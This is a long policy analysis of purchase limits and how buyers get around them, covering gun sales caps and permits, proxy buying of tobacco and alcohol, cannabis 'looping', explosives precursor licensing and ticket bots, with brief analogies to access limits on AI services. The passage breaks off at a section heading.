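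The change is too large to be chance, and it is greatest where one would expect it to be if the law had disrupted trafficking to the north-east. Comparing Virginia with neighbouring states also removes influences that affected the whole region equally, but the federal background-check law of 1994 affected states differently. Virginia already ran such checks, so the federal law should have made buying harder in some of the other states and raised Virginia's share. If so, Weil and Knox may have underestimated the effect of Virginia's own law.

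Their measure only compares the sources of guns, so it doesn't show whether fewer guns reached criminals. Suppose traffickers used to bring 100 guns to the north-east, 35 of them from Virginia. If the law eliminated 23 of the Virginian guns and nothing replaced them, the odds ratio would be about 0.34 and the total supply would fall by 23%. If traffickers instead bought 20 of the 35 in Georgia, the odds ratio would be about 0.33 and the supply would not fall. Weil and Knox concluded that the limit effectively disrupted illegal transfers between states. Their results support that conclusion for transfers from Virginia, but are equally consistent with traffickers having shifted those purchases entirely to other states.

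Traced guns are also an imperfect sample of the guns that criminals use. Police decide which guns to trace, and practice varies between departments and over time. Paul Blackman, a researcher at the National Rifle Association, argued that police did not trace most guns involved in violent crimes and that the ones they traced were unrepresentative. Tracing has become much more common since then, but ATF still warns that a traced gun was not necessarily used in a crime. Between 2019 and 2023, police linked 3.1% of traced guns to a homicide, and 9.2% were guns that someone had found.

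A trace also stops at the last recorded retail sale. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* covers about 825,000 guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023. Someone other than the buyer had the gun in 56% of cases, and the buyer had it in 13%. In the rest, police did not know who had it. The 56% includes stolen guns and lawful resales as well as straw purchases. ATF regards recovery within three years of sale as a possible sign of trafficking.

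Interstate traffic is only part of the problem. Of the guns ATF traced from 2017 to 2023, police had recovered 72% in the state where a dealer sold them. A law could cut gun exports from Virginia to New York and have little effect on shootings in Virginia, or the reverse.

Later evidence on monthly limits is thin. Maryland adopted one in 1996, and Kim and Webster set out to study its effect on the illegal market. They expected it to stop traffickers from buying many handguns at once and reselling them quickly. But the limit was part of a wider gun law, so its effect is hard to isolate. Virginia repealed its limit in 2012 and restored it in 2020. ATF found that Virginia supplied 32% of the traced guns linked to shootings along the main East Coast trafficking route between 2019 and 2023. Many of those guns were probably sold in the years without a limit, but the figure doesn't measure what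 a limit would have prevented.

### Multiple-sale reports and busy dealers

Federal law has no monthly limit, but it requires a licensed dealer to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five working days. The report goes to ATF and to state or local police. It does not stop the sale, so a collector can still buy two pistols, but it gives investigators the buyer's name before anyone has used the guns in a crime. ATF also uses the reports to speed up urgent traces. In the buyers-and-detection formula, multiple-sale reporting leaves the cap *L* unchanged and is meant to raise the chance of detection *d*.

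Of the guns ATF traced to a buyer in 2023, 9.5% had been part of a multiple sale, up from 7.7% in 2017. This suggests that most guns recovered by police would not have triggered a multiple-sale report. Each report covers one dealer over a few days, so it does not capture slower buying or purchases spread among several people. A 30-day limit would cover more transactions than the reports do, though it is unclear how many more.

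A strict monthly limit can also remove the signal that police get from multiple-sale reports, because nobody can buy two handguns in a week. Some police officers complained that the pseudoephedrine tracking system had the same effect. Limits and reports can still work together if the state records every sale and investigators look for groups of linked buyers.

Tracing can also identify shops that deserve closer inspection. Everytown (2026), a gun-control group, reports that the vast majority of trafficked guns start in a licensed dealer's stock. In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), ATF found that about 1% of dealers accounted for 57% of the guns it traced to active dealers in 1998. Newer estimates are harder to produce because Congress has restricted the release of detailed trace data since 2003.

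Concentration alone does not show that those dealers did anything wrong. A shop that sells thousands of handguns will generate more traces than one that sells ten, and shops near cities with high crime rates may have more customers who are straw purchasers. The relevant comparison is traces per gun sold, ideally among shops with similar customers. Dealers who trafficked guns themselves appeared in fewer than 2% of ATF's recent investigations, down from almost 9% in its 2000 study. ATF suggests that better screening and inspection may explain the fall, but cautions that the two studies differ in their methods. Inspectors could still look for straw purchasers at honest dealers with many traces, since a few hundred shops are easier to check than tens of thousands.

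### The court ruling against California's limit

California introduced a limit of one handgun a month in 1999 to stop straw purchasers from buying several guns and passing them on. By 2024 the limit covered all firearms, and in 2025 the state extended it to most private sales. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court struck it down that June in *Nguyen v. Bonta* (2025).

Under the Supreme Court's 2022 test, the judges first considered whether the Second Amendment covers the restricted conduct and then whether the restriction resembles historical gun laws. California argued that the amendment protects only the right to have one gun, and that spacing out purchases does not prevent anyone from owning several. The court rejected both arguments. It noted that the amendment refers to "Arms" in the plural, and compared the limit to a law that would allow only one protest a month.

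The closest historical example was a colonial Virginia law against carrying more than one gun near a Native American town. The judges thought this too different because it restricted carrying guns in certain places, not buying them. They also rejected California's comparison with historical licensing laws, reasoning that having to qualify for a licence is a lesser burden than being unable to buy a second gun for 30 days under any circumstances.

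Evidence such as Weil and Knox's could not have saved the law, because the test does not weigh a restriction's benefits against its burdens. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit shoots down California's gun limit law* questioned those benefits, arguing that because California registers every sale, a trafficker who bought three guns in June and sold them to criminals in July would be "amazingly foolish". Registration makes a straw purchaser easier to identify, but only after police recover a gun, and the buyer may expect to get away with claiming that it was lost or stolen.

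California did not ask a larger panel of judges to reconsider the case, and the ruling took effect in August 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Solidifies Decision Striking Down California 1-in-30 Firearm Ban* (2025), a statement by the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the groups that sued. The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states. Judge Owens wrote separately that the decision did not address other ways of restricting bulk and straw purchases.

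### Permits to purchase

Some states require a permit to buy a handgun, and buyers must often apply for it in person to the police. This may discourage straw purchasers, who might lie on a form in a shop but hesitate to apply at a police station. If private sellers must also ask for a permit, the law covers sales that federal background check requirements do not.

Connecticut introduced a permit-to-purchase law for handguns in October 1995, requiring a background check and safety training. *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) compared the state with a synthetic Connecticut, the method researchers also applied to Mississippi's pseudoephedrine rule. It estimated that the law was associated with a 40% fall in gun homicides over its first ten years. Homicides without guns showed no similar fall, which is some evidence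 that the fall in gun homicides was not just part of a general decline in violence.

Missouri, by contrast, repealed a long-standing permit law in August 2007. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) associated the repeal with a 23% rise in the gun homicide rate. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) covered both states over a longer period and estimated a 28% fall in gun homicides in Connecticut and a 47% rise in Missouri.

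Critics have questioned the choice of comparison and dates. Rhode Island made up more than 70% of the synthetic Connecticut, and it has so few homicides that its rate can swing widely from year to year. The economist John Lott, a prominent opponent of gun control, accused Rudolph and colleagues of ending their 2015 study in a year that made the law look more effective. They had stopped at ten years because a synthetic comparison becomes less reliable the further it extends. The longer study still found an association, but a smaller one, which suggests that the end date mattered.

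In Missouri, the act that repealed the permit requirement also expanded the right to use force in self-defence, which could also have affected homicides. The longer study includes the years after 2014, when killings rose sharply in St Louis for reasons that may have had little to do with permits. Daniel Webster, a leading advocate of permit laws, was an author of all three studies, so they are not independent.

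Trace data provide separate evidence on whether permits affect supply. If permits make it harder for criminals to get guns from local shops, a larger share of the guns that police recover should come from other states. In data from all 50 states between 2006 and 2016, permit requirements were associated with a lower share of crime guns from within the state. The in-state share also rose after Missouri repealed its permit requirement. These findings have the usual weaknesses of trace data, and a lower in-state share could partly reflect buyers crossing state lines. Together with the homicide studies, they make it more likely than not that permits reduce gun deaths, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

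Requiring a permit seems to have an effect that a background check alone does not. McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended background checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit, and found no consistent reduction in gun homicides. A straw purchaser can pass either kind of check. The difference may come from the visit to the police, the waiting time or the training requirement, but states usually adopt these together, so researchers cannot tell from these studies which one matters.

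## Alcohol, tobacco and cannabis: adults who buy for minors and shops that ignore limits

Age limits on alcohol, tobacco and cannabis are simpler than gun permits because everyone above the minimum age qualifies and the shop only has to check a date of birth. But a teenager who wants a proxy buyer can ask plenty of people, often including a sibling or friend who is a year or two older. A National Cancer Institute review of tobacco sales to minors sets out the sceptics' view that if shops stop selling to young people, other sources will replace them and cancel out the benefit. Age limits have existed alongside willing proxies for decades, so they are a good test of whether a limit can still work when some people get around it.

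### Proxy purchase in British law

In Britain, an adult who buys a restricted product on behalf of a minor commits an offence known as proxy purchasing. Scotland has had such an offence for alcohol since 1976. In England and Wales, an adult could legally buy alcohol for a child from a shop until Parliament made this an offence in 2000. The Home Office explained in its notes to the *Licensing (Young Persons) Act 2000* that the offence covers only people who act as the child's agent. A parent who buys a bottle of wine and later gives some to their child commits no offence, because the parent bought it in their own right. American gun law draws a similar line between a straw purchase and a genuine gift.

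The current law for England and Wales, the *Licensing Act 2003*, gives the buyer a defence if they had no reason to suspect that the recipient was under 18. Under the *Licensing (Scotland) Act 2005*, prosecutors must instead show that the buyer acted knowingly. The Scottish law also forbids adults to give alcohol to 16- and 17-year-olds, unless it is for drinking in private, such as at home. Scottish courts can imprison offenders for up to three months, while courts in England and Wales can only fine them.

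Scotland extended the ban on buying for minors to tobacco in April 2011, through the *Tobacco and Primary Medical Services (Scotland) Act 2010*, and England and Wales followed with the *Children and Families Act 2014*. Both later added nicotine vapes. The *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*, which became law in April, widens these offences. From 29 October 2026 they will cover all vapes, including those without nicotine, and other nicotine products such as pouches. From 1 January 2027 it will be illegal to buy tobacco on behalf of anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old that person is.

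The second change makes a temporary exclusion permanent. A 17-year-old who wants to smoke can currently wait a year, but people born in 2009 will need a proxy for life. By the end of 2040, a 32-year-old could commit an offence by buying cigarettes for a 31-year-old partner. But the lawful buyers will also grow older every year, so a teenager in 2040 will have no friends in their twenties who can legally buy cigarettes to pass on.

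The penalties for proxies are light. In England and Wales the maximum fine for buying tobacco or vapes as a proxy is £2,500, the same as for a shop that makes an illegal sale. Under the new Act, enforcement officers can instead offer a fixed penalty of £200, or £100 if paid within 14 days. The Act also repeals Scotland's offence of buying tobacco while under 18. A teenager who no longer risks prosecution may be more willing to tell the authorities who bought the cigarettes.

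### Asking strangers to buy

Teenagers without a willing friend or relative sometimes ask a stranger outside a shop, a practice known as shoulder tapping. *Propensity for Obtaining Alcohol Through Shoulder Tapping* (Toomey, Fabian and colleagues, 2007) tested how often this works. People who were old enough to buy alcohol but looked younger asked adults entering shops to buy it for them. In the first round, 8% of the adults agreed. In the second, the requesters approached only casually dressed young men, and 19% agreed. In an earlier experiment with tobacco, 32% of 1,285 adults agreed to buy it for minors.

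Even at the lowest of these rates, a teenager who keeps asking has a good chance of finding an adult who will buy. If a share *p* of strangers say yes and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of ten strangers agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

| Share who agree (*p*) | Average number of requests needed | Chance that at least one in ten agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 | 57% |
| 19% | 5.3 | 88% |
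| 32% | 3.1 | 98% |

Real teenagers can also choose whom to ask. Young smokers in Massachusetts said that other smokers, young men and shabbily dressed people were most likely to buy for them. They rarely had to pay the buyer much. In more than one town, a homeless person would buy a pack in return for a few of the cigarettes, and some strangers bought cigarettes with their own money. The recruits in pseudoephedrine rings, by contrast, expected a share of the profit.

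Shoulder tapping was common among young smokers in Minnesota. A survey in 2000 and 2001 covered more than 16,000 students in the eighth to tenth grades, roughly ages 13 to 16. Of those who had smoked in the previous month, over 40% had persuaded a stranger to buy cigarettes for them during that time. But asking takes time, and the Massachusetts smokers commonly saw it as an act of desperation, so someone who only wants an occasional cigarette may not bother.

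### When shops refuse to sell

The Massachusetts smokers lived in ten communities with unusually strict enforcement. Local officials sent underage decoys into shops, and the shops refused to sell at least 90% of the time. Researchers surveyed 68 smokers aged 12 to 19 and held focus groups with them. New smokers got most of their cigarettes from parents and friends, often by stealing from the parents. Some parents later bought cigarettes for their older teenagers, or for their children's friends. By 16 or 17, nearly all the smokers seemed to have friends who had turned 18 and would buy for them.

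Many could also still buy from shops. When the smokers under 18 were asked how often shops turned them down, their average answer was between "hardly ever" and "sometimes". The decoys were strangers to the staff, whereas real customers went to shops where they knew the assistant, who was often a teenager too. Some assistants asked friends for ID only so that the security camera would record them doing it, and accepted a library card. The 90% refusal rate for decoys therefore made the shops look much stricter than they were with local teenagers.

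National surveys suggest that proxies replaced shops on a large scale. Between 1995 and 1999, the share of American high-school smokers who usually bought their own cigarettes in a shop fell from 38.7% to 23.5%, while the share who usually gave someone else money to buy them rose from 15.8% to 29.9%. The combined share barely changed, from 54.5% to 53.4%. The smoking rate among all high-school students was about 35% in both years, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This looks like the displacement that the sceptics predicted, although cigarette prices and advertising were also changing.

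Social supply is also important for alcohol. In the US government's 2013 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, fewer than one in ten underage drinkers bought their most recent drink themselves, and about one in five paid someone else to buy it. Most of the rest got it free. For vapes, the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026) reports that 20% of British 11- to 17-year-olds have used one, even though it is illegal for shops to sell them nicotine vapes. That figure includes anyone who tried a friend's vape once, so it doesn't measure how many have a regular supplier.

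Surveys of smokers and drinkers can make an age limit look weaker than it is, because they leave out anyone the limit deterred. The Massachusetts study, for example, included only teenagers who had found a way to get cigarettes. To find out whether a limit deters anyone, researchers have to compare whole populations with and without it.

### What happens when the minimum age changes

A higher minimum age for tobacco could reduce smoking among younger teenagers because fewer people they know would be old enough to buy it for them. A 16-year-old often goes to school with 18-year-olds but rarely with 21-year-olds. In an unpublished survey of 539 high-school students, 90% of the adults who bought tobacco for minors were under 21.

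Needham, a town near Boston, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2005. The United States did the same nationally in 2019. *Community reductions in youth smoking after raising the minimum tobacco sales age to 21* (Kessel Schneider et al., 2016) compared Needham's high-school students with those in 16 nearby communities. Between 2006 and 2010, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7% in Needham and from 15% to 12% elsewhere. Drinking showed no similar difference, so Needham's teenagers do not seem to have simply become more cautious in general.

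Students in Needham could still ask an older friend to buy cigarettes for them, and 18-year-olds could buy their own in the next town. Smoking fell faster in Needham than elsewhere, which suggests that these sources did not fully replace the local shops. But this is only one town, and the survey began after the town raised the purchase age, so smoking there may already have been falling faster before the change.

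The evidence from alcohol is stronger. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compared Americans just under 21, the legal drinking age, with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from their right to buy alcohol. At 21, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and the death rate rose by 9%, even after allowing for birthday celebrations. Most people about to turn 21 must know somebody who can buy alcohol for them, yet the limit evidently reduced how much they drank. The result may not apply to 15-year-olds, who have fewer friends of legal age but may also drink for different reasons.

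Trials of stricter enforcement, with no change in the minimum age, have had mixed results. *The Effect of Enforcing Tobacco-Sales Laws on Adolescents' Access to Tobacco and Smoking Behavior* (Rigotti, DiFranza and colleagues, 1997) followed six Massachusetts communities for two years. In the three with stricter enforcement, 82% of shops came to obey the law, compared with 45% in the others. Young smokers there reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco, and smoking did not decline. Proxy buyers may have supplied the minors whom shops turned away, or the 18% of shops still breaking the law may have been enough to supply everyone. A trial in Minnesota found a 4.9% reduction in daily smoking in towns that adopted and enforced a broader set of rules.

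These studies suggest that an age limit can reduce use even when many people evade it. The most likely reason is that it deters people who would smoke or drink if it were easy but won't go to much trouble. It has less effect on committed users. American high-school students who smoked on more days of the month relied more on shops and paid proxies and less on borrowing. For tobacco and alcohol, discouraging casual users is worthwhile because the harm is spread over millions of people. The same rate of evasion would be much more serious if the main danger came from a few determined buyers.

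### Sweet Leaf and the one-ounce limit

Proxy buyers get past honest shops, but a shop can also help customers exceed a limit. Sweet Leaf was once one of the largest cannabis chains in Colorado, where adults 21 and over could buy one ounce for recreational use. Staff sold that amount to the same customers several times in one day, a practice known as looping. Someone reported the repeat purchases to the police, who began a year-long investigation. In December 2017 officers raided eight of the company's shops in Denver and Aurora.

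The company's lawyers argued that the limit applied to each transaction, so a customer could buy an ounce, leave and come back for another. City and state regulators rejected this reading, and the city revoked all 26 of the company's Denver licences, which covered seven shops and several sites that grew cannabis or made cannabis products. Prosecutors said the three owners knew about the illegal sales. All three accepted plea deals, and each received a year in prison followed by a year of parole, as Westword reported in *Sweet Leaf Owners Get a Year in Jail for Illegal Pot Sales*.

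Two former managers received 30 days in jail. Westword reported that prosecutors eventually dropped all charges against the shop assistants, but Colorado Politics' *Owners of legal pot business in Denver plead guilty to crimes* (2019) described plea agreements for 12 low-level employees that required community service. Prosecutors were also pursuing ten people accused of buying through looping.

The case shows how much depends on the unit of a cap. Suppose someone wants a pound of cannabis, which is 16 ounces, in one day:

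| What the one-ounce limit applies to | Purchases needed | Records needed to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Each transaction | 16 by one person at one shop | None |
| Each person per day at each shop | 16 by one person at 16 shops, or by 16 people at one shop | That shop's sales to each customer that day |
| Each person per day at all shops | 16 by 16 people | A record shared by all shops |

Under a per-transaction limit, someone who wants a large quantity only has to make more purchases. *L* in the buyers-and-detection formula therefore has no upper bound, so the organiser needs only one buyer.

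Colorado's regulators clarified the rule on daily purchases in 2018, after the Sweet Leaf investigation. But the state's constitution bars them from requiring cannabis shops to record customers' personal information. In a shop that keeps no such records, staff have to recognise returning customers themselves and cannot know what those customers bought elsewhere. The pseudoephedrine database solved both problems, but customers lost some privacy.

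Regulators have more power over a shop like Sweet Leaf than over most proxy buyers, because a licensed company can lose its whole business, while a teenager's older brother may face only a £200 penalty. The threat of losing a licence works best when the owners decide whether to break the rules. It is weaker against a teenage shop assistant who sells to friends without the owner's knowledge, so the Massachusetts researchers recommended fining the assistant as well as the owner.

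## Explosives precursors: licences for rare but severe misuse

Explosives precursors are chemicals that can be turned into homemade explosives. They have ordinary uses in farming, food production and science, and almost everyone who buys them is harmless. But a single dangerous buyer can kill dozens of people, so controls on these chemicals have less room for error than age limits on tobacco or alcohol. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019.

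### Who needs a licence

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) divides explosives precursors into restricted products, which members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use above a set strength, and others that stay on open sale but are subject to reporting rules. Each country may license members of the public to exceed the set strength for some restricted products, up to a higher limit that no private person may exceed. At least 17 of the 28 countries on the European Commission's list ban sales to the public outright, and at least eight issue licences. The approach of the other three is unclear from the list, which gives only the name of the national law.

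Before issuing a licence, an authority must consider the applicant's need for the product, how they plan to store it, whether a weaker version or a substitute would do, and their criminal record. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose. Licences last up to three years and can cover a single purchase. Considering substitutes goes further than a handgun background check, which covers only the buyer's eligibility. When someone applies for a restricted model, an AI developer could likewise consider whether a weaker model or another substitute would do.

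Great Britain also uses licences. Applicants prove their identity and address, have the form countersigned and pay a fee (£39.50 in 2023), according to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*. Officials then check their criminal record and health. The Home Office's *Frequently asked questions* told applicants to declare all convictions, including old ones they would not normally have to disclose. Officials automatically refuse anyone who could use a safer alternative, which rules out unblocking pipes and most other cleaning. Licence holders must report new convictions and any change in their mental health that might affect how safely they handle the product.

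The seller compares the customer's face with their photo ID, and the ID with the licence. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* also requires sellers to check that the licence covers the product, its strength and the amount, and to record the sale on the back of the licence. The next seller can then see what the customer has already bought, as an American pharmacist can with the pseudoephedrine database. But a paper licence cannot alert the police, and the record only works if every seller fills it in.

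Passing the product on is illegal too. In Great Britain an unlicensed person who possesses a restricted product faces up to two years in prison, as does a seller who supplies it without checking for a licence. EU law counts free transfers as supply, so it lacks the exceptions for gifts found in American gun law and British alcohol law. Prosecutors do not have to show who paid or what the buyer intended at the time of sale, but someone still has to discover the transfer.

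### Reporting suspicious purchases

Licensing does not cover products on open sale, and in most places it does not cover businesses. For these purchases, the authorities rely on sellers to notice suspicious behaviour. In the EU and Great Britain, sellers must report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours of becoming suspicious. Sellers, professional users and licence holders must also report a significant loss or theft within 24 hours of discovering it.

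The warning signs include being unable to explain what the product is for, wanting an unusual amount, refusing a weaker version and insisting on paying cash. *Guidance to assist you in checking a licence*, which advises British shops, adds repeated purchases over a short period that the customer cannot easily explain. EU sellers may refuse a suspicious sale but must report it either way. The reporting duty avoids a drawback of the pseudoephedrine database, which left the police with less to investigate when it blocked a purchase.

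Online marketplaces have fewer duties than shops, although the European Union noted in the preamble to its 2019 law that terrorists use them to obtain precursors. Marketplaces must look for suspicious transactions and report them, but the individual seller is responsible for checking a buyer's identity and licence. A marketplace is not liable under the law for missing a suspicious transaction if its procedures were reasonable.

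Even attentive sellers will mostly report harmless people. Suppose shops make a million sales a year, ten of them to people planning an attack, and staff report 80% of the dangerous buyers and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The police receive about 5,008 reports, and eight of them, or one in 626, concern real plots. If staff report more cautiously, flagging only 40% of the dangerous buyers and 0.05% of the harmless ones, about one report in 126 concerns a real plot, but six of the ten dangerous buyers go unreported. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous buyers are rare. A report is therefore useful mainly when police can combine it with other information about the same person.

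### Business buyers and the 2011 attacks in Norway

The rules for businesses differ from those for the public, and vary between countries:

| Place | Private buyers of restricted products | Business buyers of restricted products |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries with a ban | May not buy | No licence under the EU rules, but the seller checks who they are and what the product is for |
| EU countries with licensing | Need a licence for the products the country allows | Same as above |
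| Great Britain | Need a licence | Same as above |
| Northern Ireland | Need a licence | Need a licence for certain products; otherwise the seller checks |

Farms, laboratories and factories use far more of these chemicals than hobbyists do, so requiring a licence for every business customer would be a large burden. But exempting businesses gives a dangerous buyer a reason to pose as one. The authorities review private applicants, while the seller, who profits from the sale, reviews business customers.

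The most serious known case is Anders Behring Breivik's. He killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight of them with a bomb in central Oslo. He had registered a farming business and later rented a farm, so his fertiliser order looked ordinary to the agricultural supplier that filled it. The official inquiry's 2012 report described these preparations and examined what the authorities had known about them. A shell company that opens an AI account can exploit the same assumption that a registered business has a business purpose.

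In late 2010, Norwegian customs officers gave the security service a list of people who had ordered from a foreign chemical supplier, as part of an international effort to track precursors. Breivik was on the list because of a small order, but the security service did not investigate him before the attacks. The inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of him with better working methods and a broader focus, but found no grounds to say that it could and should have prevented the attacks.

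A licence requirement for private buyers would probably have changed little. It might have stopped the small foreign order, if it covered that product and the foreign seller obeyed it, but he could have ordered through the farm. Norway has since banned sales of restricted products to the public, but the current EU definition of a professional user still includes part-time farmers, regardless of how much land they have. He would have needed to give the supplier an identity document, a company number and an intended use, all of which he had. His intended use would have matched his registered trade.

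He also fits poorly into the buyers-and-detection formula, because he needed only one buyer. Spreading the purchases among recruits would have added people who might talk. With a single buyer, the chance of escaping detection is 1 − *d*, and the farm made a large order look normal, which kept *d* low.

Requiring businesses to hold a licence might have done more. Northern Ireland has done this for certain products since the 1970s because of its security situation, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025). An official could have asked what a newly registered farmer was growing, or compared his name with the customs list. A criminal record check alone would probably not have stopped him, because he owned guns lawfully and so had already passed one official review. The benefit would have depended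 on whether the official visited the farm or spoke to the security service. Every genuine farmer would also have needed a licence.

The EU and Great Britain chose to strengthen the sellers' checks instead. The EU's 2013 law restricted only the public. A Commission report, as summarised by the European Parliament, recommended extending that law to professional users, and the 2019 version requires sellers to check them. Great Britain introduced similar checks in October 2023, after a review prompted by the 2017 bombings in Manchester and London. Its *Consultation paper* had said that checks on professional users were especially relevant to chemicals that shops do not routinely sell to the public.

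These checks are better at exposing a fake business than at detecting a customer who lies about what the chemicals are for. Someone who invents a company may fail, while someone who registers a real one and behaves plausibly will usually pass. In Great Britain, business customers can send their identity documents electronically, and a seller has to check a regular customer only every 18 months unless the order changes. The EU requires a new check after a year, or sooner if an order differs significantly from earlier ones. The sellers' records may still help the police, who can inspect them for 18 months after a sale and match them with a tip from another source.

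### Why the effect is hard to measure

The Commission evaluated the 2013 law and found it "only partially effective", according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018). The Commission credited the law with reducing the amount of precursors on the market and increasing the detection of potential threats. Neither result shows that attacks became less likely, since hobbyists may account for most of the drop in sales, and detections may have risen because there were more plots. The European Union acknowledged in 2019 that the earlier controls had not adequately prevented criminals from obtaining precursors.

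Counting attacks avoids this problem but takes a very long time. Suppose a country suffers one such attack every five years on average, and attacks occur independently. If the average number of attacks per year is *λ*, the chance of no attack in *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). The table compares a rule that has no effect (*λ* = 0.2) with a rule that halves the risk (*λ* = 0.1).

| Years without an attack | Chance if the rule does nothing | Chance if the rule halves the risk |
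|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 22% |

After five quiet years, someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only 62% confident that the rule works. Chance alone would become an unlikely explanation only after about 15 quiet years, and by then the chemicals, the attackers and the police would all have changed. Governments also tend to tighten controls soon after an attack, when a quieter period might follow anyway. Equally, an attack a year after a new law does not show that the law is useless.

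The British government faced this difficulty when it estimated the value of its 2023 changes. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) put the cost at between £0.1 million and £1.2 million over ten years, with a central estimate of £0.6 million. It gave no monetary value for the benefits, so the policy's estimated net value was a loss of £0.6 million.

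One way around this is to calculate how many attacks the rules would have to prevent to pay for themselves. Assuming, for illustration, that a serious attack costs society £100 million, the rules break even if they prevent 0.006 of an attack over ten years. At the rate of one attack every five years, that means cutting the expected number from 2 to 1.994, or by 0.3%. That seems a low bar, which supports trying cheap measures before there is proof that they work. But a nearly useless measure could also meet it, so the calculation is little help in choosing between two cheap measures.

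Whether licensing is justified also depends on the burdens it imposes, including those on lawful users. British hobbyists objected to a proposed limit on the strength of product that licence holders could buy. They considered it disproportionate and doubted that it would improve security, and the government dropped it. The EU does have such limits. Neither the British government nor the EU can easily show that its choice is right, although the two approaches affect hobbyists very differently.

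There are few figures on how the rules operate. In 2020 the Commission adopted a programme to monitor the law, but its public overview contains no totals for licences, refusals or suspicious-purchase reports. The British Retail Consortium told the government in *Amendment to the Poisons Act 1972* that it had no data on the quantities its members sold. Even complete figures would be ambiguous, since a country that receives few reports may have few plots or shops that miss suspicious purchases.

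Test purchases can provide firmer evidence of whether sellers refuse customers without a licence. Inspectors can pose as such customers and record how often shops and websites sell to them. These sales are frequent enough to measure, unlike attacks. But the tobacco trials showed that shops can reliably refuse inspectors and still sell to people they know. Tests using buyers with no licence or business also don't show whether sellers would question a buyer with a real farm registration. To test that, inspectors would have to set up plausible businesses of their own and see whether sellers asked further questions.

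Investigators can also examine each known plot, including those that failed, and establish where the plotter got or tried to get precursors. A refused purchase that led to an arrest is direct evidence that a control worked at least once. Such cases are few, and they leave out anyone who gave up unnoticed. Displacement is also difficult to measure, because plotters who were refused and then chose another weapon are hard to find.

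In their 2018 report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*, the US National Academies compared several options, including banning sales to private buyers, licensing those buyers and keeping a registry of purchases. The report recommended that the authorities concentrate on retail sales, particularly online, and give more support to voluntary measures by businesses. It also called for more detailed and rigorous analysis of specific proposals before the government chose among them.

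The EU and the UK are reviewing their laws on explosives precursors. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* records that the Commission said in July 2024 it would revise the EU rules to address shortcomings identified by a new evaluation. The Commission was still working on that evaluation, which draws partly on a survey of opinions on the law's effectiveness, in November 2025. In March 2026 the Home Office invited businesses to take part in research on how the UK's 2023 changes work in practice, according to the update history of *Explosives precursors and poisons* (2023). The first formal review of those changes is due before October 2028, five years after they took effect.

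## Concert tickets: per-customer limits enforced through online accounts

Online ticket sellers limit purchases in much the same way that AI companies limit their services. The seller sees only an account, a payment card, an email address, a phone number and an internet address, and treats each distinct set of details as a different customer, whereas a pharmacist or gun dealer meets the customer and checks photo ID. Ticket sales show how well a per-customer cap works when one buyer controls many accounts, some in invented names and some borrowed or bought from other people.

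GAO's *Event Ticket Sales* (2018) explains that performers often charge less for popular shows than fans would pay, partly to keep tickets affordable. Limits are needed because brokers can buy these tickets, resell them for more and keep the difference.

### Bulk buying in New York and the BOTS Act

In January 2016 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, published the results of a three-year investigation. It found that on 8 December 2014 a single broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in the first minute of the sale, according to Talk of the Sound's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Findings of Investigation into Consumer Abuses in Live Entertainment* (2016). The broker used a bot, a program that automates purchases. The posted limit was four tickets, according to ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*, so the broker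 bought 253 times the limit.

In *Prepared Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Schneiderman (2016) reported that three of the biggest bot users bought more than 140,000 New York tickets over three years. Brokers resold tickets at an average of 49% above face value. Fans also missed out because organisers of the most popular concerts set aside an average of 54% of tickets for industry insiders and for presales to groups such as holders of certain credit cards. Even a perfectly enforced limit on the general sale would have covered fewer than half of the tickets at these concerts.

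New York had introduced civil penalties for using bots in 2010, but many brokers kept using them. One wrote that he would stop only if he risked criminal charges. Schneiderman argued that brokers could easily pay the penalties out of their profits, some of which came from states where bots were legal.

Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act. It bans bypassing a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits or the order in which people buy. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, and state attorneys general can bring civil cases. The Act does not seem to cover a fan who asks a friend to buy within the limit on the friend's own account, since neither bypasses a control.

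The FTC had enforced the law only once before President Trump ordered a crackdown on ticket resale in March 2025, according to AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026).

### The case against Key Investment Group

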